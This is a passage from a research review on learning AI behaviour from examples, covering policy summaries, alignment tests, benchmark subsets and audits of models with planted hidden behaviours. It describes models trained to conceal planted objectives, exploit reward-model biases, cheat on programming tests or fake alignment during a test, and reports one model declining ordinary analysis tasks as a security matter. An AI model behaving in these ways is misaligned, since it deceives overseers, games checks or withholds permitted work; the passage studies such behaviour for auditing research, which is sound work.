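Other methods select the moments when the most is at stake, without assuming anything about the viewer's beliefs. One is HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's 2018 method for summarising an agent's behaviour. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) describes how it measures a situation's importance, which is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. HIGHLIGHTS also requires variety, so that the summary doesn't repeat one dramatic moment.

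Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead call a situation critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all the actions by more than a threshold. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9 and −50 in one situation, and 10, −50 and −50 in another. The difference between best and worst is 60 in both, but the difference between best and average is about 20 in the first and 40 in the second, where only one action is safe.

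The values are the policy's own estimates, so if a car has not learned that a red light matters, red lights will be missing from its critical situations, and the viewer has to notice their absence. People found this hard in a study with 72 participants. The researchers constructed sets of critical situations for the video game Pong, each with at most one flaw. People's trust fell sharply if a set showed the program making a wrong move (p < 0.0001), but not significantly if the set lacked an important kind of situation.

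The second study used two trained driving policies with similar crash rates, about one crash every 700 time steps for one and every 640 for the other. However, the worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people saw both policies, either in ten critical situations each, in random situations or in a minute of continuous driving. They then said how likely they would be to take control in new situations. Only those who had seen critical situations were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly.

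### Viewers who copy and viewers who infer

A viewer may predict a robot's actions without thinking about its goal, by assuming it will repeat what it did in the most similar situation they have seen. Suppose a rescue robot goes left around a pond to reach a hospital. If the hospital then moves to the right, this viewer still expects the robot to go left, while a viewer who has inferred the goal expects it to go right.

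Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, simulated viewers who infer an agent's goals and viewers who copy its actions. They tested both in a grid world, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment. For each kind of viewer, they selected a summary of 12 or 24 situations with the agent's actions. The viewers generally reconstructed the policy best from the summary designed for them, and often did much worse with the other one. Inferring goals worked better in the grid world, while copying gave more accurate predictions in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator.

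They also asked 147 people to study a summary from the grid world or the HIV simulator and predict the agent's actions in situations the summary did not include. People seemed to reason differently in the two settings, and a summary that matched their reasoning improved their predictions in some cases. A teacher therefore can't use one model of the viewer for every task.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) continues this work with a fully Bayesian method for choosing which situations and actions to show.

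### Letting people ask

Viewers might also choose the situations themselves. Qian and Unhelkar asked 24 people to learn the policies of three simulated robots, each from 25 examples. For one robot, a program selected all the examples using Huang and colleagues' 2017 method. For another, participants set up situations and asked what the robot would do. For the third, participants could divide the 25 examples between their own questions and a program's lessons. The order of these conditions varied between participants.

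People then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and were right 75% of the time on average. The conditions did not differ significantly in how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or ranked the robot's goals (p = 0.22). Only people's opinions of the learning experience differed significantly (p = 0.049).

The largest reported gap was for a recycling robot: people scored 90% with the mixed approach and 68% with the program's examples alone. But only eight people used each approach with each robot. The mixed approach also used a different selection program and included quizzes, so the gap can't be attributed to the freedom to ask questions. People who chose all their own examples did about as well as those with the mixed approach, which suggests that the program's lessons added little. In the earlier study of time series, free experiments didn't help either, so there is still more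 evidence that people prefer interaction than that it improves their predictions.

The number of possible situations did not reliably predict how hard a robot was to understand. The recycling robot had about 80,000 possible situations, and many people found it intuitive. Many had the most trouble with a robot that had only 400. That robot sometimes drove backwards and headed for the nearest odd-numbered door while avoiding the even-numbered ones, a rule few people would consider before seeing the examples.

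### A short test of an agent's goals

Checking whether an agent's goals match a person's may take fewer examples than learning what the agent's goals are. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that can establish whether the goals match, and compare it to a driving test. The agent answers questions chosen by the tester.

An agent with policy π′ is ε-aligned with a person's reward function R if, for every state s,

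V*<sub>R</sub>(s) − V<sup>π′</sup><sub>R</sub>(s) ≤ ε.

The first term is the highest total reward achievable from that state, and the second is the total reward the agent achieves, both measured by the person's standards. Exact alignment means ε = 0. The shortest test is the smallest set of questions that keeps the rates at which misaligned agents pass and aligned agents fail within chosen limits.

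A short test with a guarantee requires two main assumptions. The agent must be rational, meaning it always maximises some reward function, and this function must be a weighted sum of features the tester also uses. Each choice between a good and a bad action then puts a limit on the weights. Many of these limits follow from others, so the tester can drop them.

Suppose a delivery robot assigns a penalty s to each step and p to each puddle. On one map, it can avoid puddles by detours of two, three or six extra steps. The tester would take the first two detours but would rather cross a puddle than walk six extra steps. To check that the robot would make the same choices, the tester only needs to ask whether it would walk three extra steps to avoid a puddle (p > 3s) and whether it would cross one to save six (p < 6s). If both answers are yes, s must be positive, so the robot would also take the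 two-step detour.

A robot whose penalty for crossing a puddle equals that of 4 steps passes this test, as does one whose penalty equals that of 5.5 steps. They behave identically on this map, so the tester doesn't need to tell them apart. They would behave differently on a map with a five-step detour, and the test doesn't guarantee correct behavior there.

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify an agent exactly by reading its weights, sampling its rewards or values, or asking which of two courses of action it prefers. With k features, the tester needs at most k samples of the reward. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water, the tester can verify any rational agent with two preference questions, asking whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking and whether it would rather walk on ground than enter water.

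The guarantee no longer holds if the tester can only ask what the agent would do in a given state, since the agent may act differently the next time. An agent whose reward is always zero is also a problem, because every action is equally good for it, so it counts as rational whatever it does and can give the right answers by accident. For testers who can only ask about actions, the researchers tried three approximate methods in random grid worlds. Asking about critical situations took the most questions, many of them redundant. A method adapted from machine teaching needed fewer questions and was nearly always accurate. A third method needed the fewest but passed more misaligned agents.

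People often can't write down their own reward function, so in a driving simulator, a program inferred it from choices between pairs of paths and built a test from those choices. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 original questions. An initial pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate, so the perfect accuracy applies only to the simulated person.

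Another theorem appears to remove the restriction to one map. Two queries can establish ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the available actions and their effects differ. However, the tester must be able to construct any environment, and each query reveals the agent's entire policy in one of them. For a robot with 80,000 states, two queries could mean reading 160,000 actions.

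All the guarantees also assume that the agent's answers and its later actions come from the same reward function. An agent that gave the preferred answers during the test and then pursued something else would violate the proofs' assumption of rationality, and could pass the test.

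## Experiments in which a machine reads or picks the examples

Testing human readers is slow, so experiments with them are often small. A program can make thousands of predictions and start every trial with no memory of the last, so experimenters can try many example sets on the same reader. The program can also choose the next input itself, run the target model on it, and repeat this until it has an explanation.

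### Agents that question a hidden function

In 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues published *FIND*, a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions generated from known rules, so each had a known correct description. Half the functions take numbers, and most of the others edit strings of text. The rest respond to words connected with a concept, such as plants, or return a fact, such as a country's capital. Many have a complication, such as random noise or an exception. For example, one returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" if the country is in South America. An agent built on a language model could run a function on inputs of its choice and then had to describe it.

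For numerical functions, the agent also wrote code. The code g passed if its error relative to the true function f, over inputs from −128 to 128, was small enough:

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

When a description was in words, an evaluator model read it and chose which of three input–output pairs fitted it. If the description was "returns the capital", the right choice might be Germany → Berlin, with Germany → Europe and ruby → red as the alternatives. The evaluator answered ten questions per function, and guessing would give a score of about 0.33.

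Both tests are lenient about exceptions. For example, if a function returns x except between 60 and 70, where it returns roughly 0, code that ignores the exception has an error of about 0.03 and passes easily. Two of the ten questions about the function with the South American exception concern that exception, so a description that omits it can still match the other eight.

Even so, the best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code passed for 33% of the numerical functions and 23% of the string functions. It often missed small exceptions and sometimes never tried the right inputs. The language models tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders.

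Schwettmann and colleagues also gave the models ten ready-made inputs per function, two related to it and eight unrelated, from lists that people had compiled. These were GPT-4's scores on the three-way test:

| Type of function | Own queries only | Ten supplied inputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a concept | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Returns a fact | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The supplied inputs were in effect a set of examples from a teacher who knew the answer. For concepts, this set was far more useful than the agent's own search, and further queries added nothing. For facts, neither source was clearly better than the other, but using both was clearly better than using either alone.

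GPT-4 is several generations old, and later agents do more. Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to recover hidden programs and equations. The models stopped improving when they could only observe, but improved when they could run their own tests. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Other agents now investigate language models instead of constructed functions. One traced Gemma's coding mistake to the parameter names, and others search for planted behaviours.

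### The facts that fix a decision

Arunkumar and colleagues gave their agents the narrower task of explaining a single decision. The decision comes from a hand-written policy that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. Each request to act has ten features, such as the requested tool, the destination of the data and whether the data include credentials. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to run the policy on all of them.

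A set of features is *sufficient* for a decision if every request with the same values for those features gets the same decision. A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In one case, the policy blocked an email that would have sent credentials to a public website. The minimal sufficient set was the tool, the destination and the presence of credentials. The user also had two earlier violations and a "destructive" declared purpose, but neither fact was necessary for the block.

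The agent sees the request and the decision but not the policy, and it has 30 turns. In each turn it can *probe* (change some features and see the new decision) or *check* (name a set of features and learn whether it is sufficient). A simple deletion procedure always succeeds in ten checks. It starts with all ten features and tries removing them one at a time, discarding a feature only if the remaining set is still sufficient.

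A method that changes one feature at a time and names those that reverse the decision found a minimal set in only 52% of 64 test cases. It can fail when several rules apply at once. Suppose an email to a public website contains both credentials and personal data, and its declared purpose is external sharing. One rule blocks it because of the credentials and another because of the personal data, so removing either kind of data leaves the other rule in force. Only a change of destination reverses the decision. The method therefore names only the destination, which doesn't explain the block by itself.

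The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude models and a Google Gemini model on 120 cases, with extended reasoning switched off. An answer counted as exact only if it was one of the minimal sufficient sets. Some runs included an extra instruction to drop any feature the set didn't need. The last two columns give the average number of queries per case without that instruction.

| Model | Exact | Exact with instruction | Probes | Checks |
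|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 75% | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 51% | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 43% | 1.5 | 10.9 |

Flash-Lite relied mostly on checks. It named a sufficient set 94% of the time, but on average the set had about two features too many. Sonnet's score mainly reflects a formatting rule. In 55 cases, it wrote prose twice instead of the required command, which ended the test with an empty answer. When it gave an answer, it was exact more than 90% of the time. A fourth model, Claude Opus 5, declined most cases because it treated them as a security task. It was exact in all 21 it answered, but those were easier than average.

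A small model trained on 2,000 worked runs of the deletion procedure was exact in 92% of the 64 test cases on this policy, using ten checks and no probes, compared with 81% for Haiku with the extra instruction (p = 0.12). On three public policies that it had not seen in training, however, the small model was exact only 48% of the time, while Haiku was exact in all 47 cases. The small model had learned a fixed sequence of checks rather than a general method, so it made ten checks even on a policy with three features.

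Checks are possible here because a computer can run the policy on every request. A classifier of photographs or text has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Probes alone can show that a set of features is insufficient, but proving it sufficient generally requires trying every combination of the other features, since any untried combination could be an exception.

### How much of a drawing a model needs

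Experiments with machine readers can also show how simple a single example can be. In *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models*, Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) simplified drawings step by step and tested at each step whether models that accept both pictures and text recognised them. They measured a concept's teaching size in straight line segments instead of bits, counting the segments in the simplest drawing that the model named correctly in at least 25 of 50 trials.

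The drawings came from an online game in which people had 20 seconds to sketch an object. The researchers took about 50 drawings of each of 20 concepts, and a program gradually straightened the strokes until each was a single straight line. One drawing of a car went from 48 segments to 17, then 12, then 7. The program never removed a whole stroke, so an even simpler drawing might have worked. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, received each drawing both as a picture and as a list of coordinates in a drawing language.

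The models recognised concepts much more easily from pictures than from coordinates. At least one model identified each of the 20 concepts from pictures, but by the paper's count only 12 of them from coordinates. The average teaching size was 6.7 segments for pictures and 11.5 for coordinates.

The researchers also asked whether the concepts that need the fewest segments as pictures are the same ones that need the fewest as coordinates. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if there is no association.

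| Model | Concepts ranked | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | 2 | 1.00 |
| Llama | 3 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 0.87 |
| Gemini | 8 | 0.57 |
| Claude | 8 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.00 |

The paper's title claims more than this. Pixtral's score covers only two concepts, and a random ordering of two concepts would agree perfectly half the time, so the score is very weak evidence. For GPT-4o, five of the ten pairs of concepts kept their order and five reversed it. None of the correlations is negative, which is some evidence of a shared ranking, but there are too few concepts to say how strong it is.

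The models' priors also affect the results. "House" was among the concepts that models recognised most often, but also among their most common wrong guesses. A drawing of a house may therefore need few lines partly because a model tends to guess "house" when it can't make out the drawing. When drawings were given as coordinates, how often models wrongly guessed a concept had a correlation of 0.91 with how common its name is in books, compared with 0.43 when they were given as pictures. Freitas and colleagues found that the correlations between the rankings were similar after adjusting for word frequency, although word frequency is only a rough measure of what a model expects.

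### Which answers a prompt settles

Language models can pick up a task from a few demonstrations in a prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and the demonstrations are a teaching set if only one possible rule fits them. *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (Ansari, Dutta and Das, 2026) works out when that happens for relations such as "is a prerequisite for". If algebra is a prerequisite for calculus and calculus for mechanics, then algebra is a prerequisite for mechanics. Such a relation has no loops, and some pairs of items may have no order.

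Their first theorem determines whether a prompt settles a particular question. Start with the positive demonstrations and add everything that follows from them. The answer to "is A a prerequisite for B?" is then:

- yes, if that link is already there;
- no, if adding the link would create a loop or imply something that a negative demonstration rules out;
- undetermined in every other case.

Suppose a prompt states that algebra is a prerequisite for calculus but not for statistics. Then calculus cannot be a prerequisite for statistics, because algebra would be one too. The prompt does not determine whether statistics is a prerequisite for calculus.

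A second theorem gives the number of demonstrations needed to settle every question about a known list of items. The prompt has to include every direct link, meaning one with no other item in between, and enough negative demonstrations to rule out every possible extra link. For ten courses in a single sequence, nine demonstrations are enough. Ten unrelated courses need 90, the most for any arrangement of ten, because each course could be a prerequisite for any of the other nine and each possible link has to be ruled out separately. If the prompt also states that it lists every direct link, the unrelated courses need no demonstrations, while the sequence still needs nine.

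Randomly chosen demonstrations can leave some answers undetermined even when they cover nearly every case. Four items have 12 ordered pairs. Ansari and colleagues checked all 219 possible partial orders of four items and found that, after 11 random pairs, the 12th was still undetermined in about 45% of cases.

These theorems are about logic, so they apply to any reader. If the prompt doesn't settle a question, a language model that answers it wrongly hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, and one that answers it correctly may have used background knowledge. With real course names, a model could know the answer without any demonstrations. To find out what a model learned from the prompt, an experimenter therefore needs to use invented names and ask only questions that the prompt settles.

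### Machine readers as substitutes for people

If a program can predict a target model from an example set, the set contains enough information for a reader with that program's assumptions. A person with other assumptions may learn much less from it. The simulated learner in the necklace experiment did slightly better than people. The simulated reader used to choose photographs for Bayesian teaching could not predict which ones would help people anticipate the network's errors.

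Machines can also use formats and quantities of information that people can't. Few people could recognise a cat from a list of coordinates, and nobody would read thousands of examples to understand one model. A language model that reads another language model's outputs may have a further advantage, because the two were probably trained on similar text and may share habits. It is equally hard to infer from a machine's failure that people would fail. GPT-4 often started with uninformative words, but a person who saw its results might quickly have thought of better ones. Freitas and colleagues suggest that the concepts with the simplest drawings are those that people find simple, but they didn't test any people.

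There is better evidence for a narrower substitution, using a program instead of people to judge whether a finished description fits an output. In Schwettmann and colleagues' benchmark, the evaluator's choices correlated strongly with those of people who did the same three-way test. Inferring the description from examples is a different task, and a program's success at it is a reason to test the examples on people but doesn't make that test unnecessary.

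### A hundred questions instead of 14,000

Machines also select examples to estimate a model's total score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. This is a more modest goal than predicting the model's outputs. If two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly, one could be right and the other wrong on as many as 60% of the questions.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions, to 100. They used the records of several hundred earlier models, which show who answered what correctly, and a statistical model from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each language model a set of abilities θ, and each question a set of required abilities α and a difficulty β. The probability of a correct answer is

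p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(α·θ − β)</sup>).

If ability is a single number θ, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with α = 2 and β = 1, and a model with θ = 0 has a 27% chance. The method groups questions with similar α and β, picks one from each group, and gives more weight to questions from larger groups.

The new model answers only the selected questions, and its score combines two estimates. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which the model answers 100 and gets 70 right. Weighting these answers by group size gives, say, 68%. The answers also give an estimate of θ, from which the method predicts the other 900. If it expects 64% of those to be correct, the second estimate is (70 + 576) / 1,000, or 64.6%. The final score is

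λ × (first estimate) + (1 − λ) × (second estimate), where λ = b² / (v + b²).

Here v is the variance of the first estimate and b is the typical bias of the second. If v is 0.0005 and b is 0.03, λ is about 0.64 and the final score is 66.8%.

With 100 questions from each dataset, the average error was about two percentage points on four popular benchmarks. MMLU counts as one dataset, although it covers 57 subjects. A purely random set of 100 questions would give an average error of about four points for a model that gets half of them right. The method also worked on newer models, with an average error of 1.9 points on MMLU, but these models came out between 30 December and 18 January, at most a few weeks after the latest of the earlier models.

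The method needs so few questions because it starts from a strong assumption that a new model will resemble earlier ones. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that errors could grow if a model fails easy questions but answers hard ones, or if capabilities rise rapidly, so they recommend updating the questions regularly. *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a 2026 survey of benchmark compression, repeats this advice and adds that researchers should test each subset on newly released models. *Scales++* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by choosing questions based on their cognitive demands instead of earlier models' mistakes. Its average error was 3.2 points when using 0.25% of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of benchmarks.

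Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat each question as a variable in a regression that predicts the total score, without using the theory of abilities. Their method selects questions that are informative about the total but not about one another. If every earlier model got two questions either both right or both wrong, the second adds nothing. The method generally gave smaller errors than the older ones, except when there were very few earlier models to learn from.

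Careful selection may matter less than these results suggest. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that distinguishing models with similar scores requires larger subsets, and that at that size random questions are often good enough. *EffiEval* (2025) also finds random selection hard to beat, but notes that averaging over repeated random draws makes random selection look better, because the average effectively uses more questions.

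A single random subset can still produce large errors. According to *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a major cause is that the subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so an easy subset raises all their scores, and comparing more models doesn't cancel the error.

Rankings can stay correct despite such a shift. If three agents would score 20%, 40% and 60% on a full benchmark but score 30%, 50% and 70% on an easy subset, every score is ten points too high but the order is correct. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that subsets predicted agents' rankings more reliably than their scores, even for newer agents and for agents with different supporting software. Its method keeps tasks of medium difficulty, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones.

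## Direct comparisons with tools that read a model's internals

A reader who can see a model's activations might understand it better than one who has only examples, and several research groups have tested this. Three kinds of tool appear repeatedly in these tests:

- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a small number of features. Each feature has a label, such as "AI regulation", based on the texts that activate it.
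- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* is a pair of models trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Karvonen and colleagues tested all three with CHIVE, the system that traced Gemma's coding mistake to the parameter names. CHIVE works in four steps:

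1. It runs the target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether any given response shows the behaviour.
3. An agent makes 5 to 15 different edits to the prompt, runs the target model 30 times on each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
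4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well these results support the agent's explanation.

The explanations may be partly wrong, so the test uses only the measured effects of the edits. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Renaming Gemma's parameters changed its error rate by 83 points, so the claim that renaming them matters counts as true.

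A predictor, again a language model, saw one transcript from the target model, the usual rate of the behaviour and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would matter. Some predictors could also use one of the three tools up to five times, but none could try the edit, since that would have revealed the answer. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

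| Predictor's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The researchers still found no improvement after varying the number of tool calls, switching to another target model, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better ways to use each tool.

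The transcript is effectively a single example of the target model's behaviour, but the score of about 0.8 can't be attributed to that example alone, because the predictor already knows a lot about how language models behave.

### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use the tools' outputs. For the coding mistake, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names were responsible. But other outputs were misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool mentioned in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor decided that changing the default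 would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely any connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the connection for only three of 479 claims where the edit mattered. Vaguer clues were common, but the predictor could generally get the same information from the transcript. The autoencoder also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, which raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%.

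Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that training rewards a description if the second model can reconstruct the activation from it, but never requires the description to rule out similar ones that are false. Denamganaï tested one released autoencoder, using its own second model as the reader. The correct description beat descriptions taken from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against descriptions that differed from it by a single false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not clearly better than chance. Examples can fail in the same way if they distinguish the target model's function from very different alternatives but not from similar ones. This was a small test of one autoencoder, however, and covered only claims about the conversation, not about the model's own processing.

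People who use these tools often defend them as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English with the answers left in the original language. The researchers described the four behaviours, but not their causes, to two older Claude models and asked each for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. So the tool wasn't needed to think of these causes, although it might have helped researchers choose among possible explanations.

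Karvonen and colleagues still don't think their results make the tools useless. Most behaviours they tested were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. AI companies also use the tools to investigate what a model believed, for example whether it knew it was concealing something, and there may be no clean prompt edit that answers such a question. All three tools read activations, so the test doesn't show whether tools that analyse weights or circuits would do better. For now, the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive evidence.

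The test also gives the transcript an advantage, because every cause in the test can be revealed by editing the prompt. Such a cause is at least present in the text, where a careful reader could notice it.

### Searching for planted behaviours

A *planted behaviour* is one that researchers train into a model so that they can score investigators on whether they find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version flatters every user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

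Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in a model by training it either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it. Before any training against confession, the models trained on documents revealed their behaviour in about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so in about 9%. The researchers then trained some models on rewritten answers that gave nothing away, and trained the others with KTO, a stronger method that also penalises the original confessions. KTO reduced the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

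The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. After each investigation, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each configuration. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success |
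|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text instead of answering a user. With simulated user messages, it writes the user's side of a conversation. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the target model's answer. When the agent had to write its own inputs, these techniques were no better than chat alone, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. They worked when another language model generated a varied set of inputs, ran the target model on all of them and gave the agent the input–output pairs.

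The best results therefore came from large sets of examples, but not always from examples of the planted behaviour. A model trained on documents describing its behaviour may produce similar documents when it continues raw text, so an investigator can read a description of the behaviour instead of inferring it from examples. On such models, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and in 82.6% after KTO.

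### How training changes the result

The value of the internal tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The table compares the average of five such tools with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
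| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The tools behind these averages differed widely in how much they helped. Steering towards honesty often made a model admit to faults it didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. On the models in the first row, this steering lowered the success rate by 11 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and another form of steering, derived from prompts that elicit confessions, were the most useful.

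Black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs, also had trouble with the hardest models. On models trained on conversations and with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a real model might acquire a harmful tendency, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on several kinds.

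Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy for internal tools to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* reports that training a model on a narrow subject leaves biases in its activations that simple methods can read, even on unrelated text. In a model trained to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but doesn't appear in the prompt. The natural behaviours in CHIVE were caused by ordinary parts of the prompt, so there was no such concept to find. This may be why tools that had helped to find planted behaviours did not help there.

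### Evidence that the agent did not use

Two of the planted behaviours show when a tool can help. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the version trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 each with prefilled answers and text completion.

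Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

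A tool could also provide the right evidence without helping the agent. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without generated prompts. For a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

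The same thing happened with evidence from behaviour. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation continued, and summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent interpreted it as ordinary flattery. With an example set, this would be a failure of the reader's prior, since flattery is a more familiar explanation than enthusiasm that grows with every message. A teacher who knew the reader was likely to make this mistake could correct it by adding an example with a calm first answer and a cheerful tenth one.

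### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a planted flaw. The organisers had taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate, even in recipes for omelettes. The organisers trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, and it then exploited others that were described only in its training text. They also trained it not to reveal why it did so.

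After investigating freely, each team received one of the odd behaviours. The team had to find its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams had access to the model and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team had no training data and failed.

Every successful team found the small part of the data that described the biases, and could then read the full list or get it from the model. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that the sentence activated. One of those features was also active on the training documents about reward models.

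Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar to the same sentence worked equally well, although the tool had seemed to extract a secret from the model. The sparse autoencoder had an advantage when the search began with an odd output. Searching the data for texts like the chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

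Some behavioural methods also gave useful clues. When the teams began the model's answer with what looked like a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Collecting odd outputs was less helpful. Adding chocolate to a recipe has no obvious connection with the other 51 behaviours, so a reader who hasn't thought of reward models would have to learn each behaviour separately. Even a reader who has thought of them needs to know which biases the model believes reward models have, and the documents listed all of those biases.

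One contest with four teams can't establish how much each kind of access is worth, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. In particular, a small part of the training data may not explain a real model's faults.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An investigator who has an earlier version of the model can compare the two versions to find what changed, which is called *model diffing*. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two forms of this on the AuditBench models. One form subtracts the original model's weights from the trained model's weights, splits the difference into components and keeps only the strongest one. If the new behaviour is concentrated in that component, this separates it from the other effects of training.

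The other form is described as a black-box method and compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next word. Suppose a word has a probability of 2% in the trained model and 0.1% in the original. It would appear in only one of every 50 ordinary samples, but the method favours it because training has made it 20 times more likely. The method is not strictly black-box, since it needs these probabilities and not just the finished text.

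The weight-based method substantially improved on earlier methods for models that had learned from documents, but was close to the baseline for those that had learned from conversations. Access to the weights helped here, but the black-box method performed just as well. The black-box method also worked without the original model, by using a reference model with a prompt about safety.

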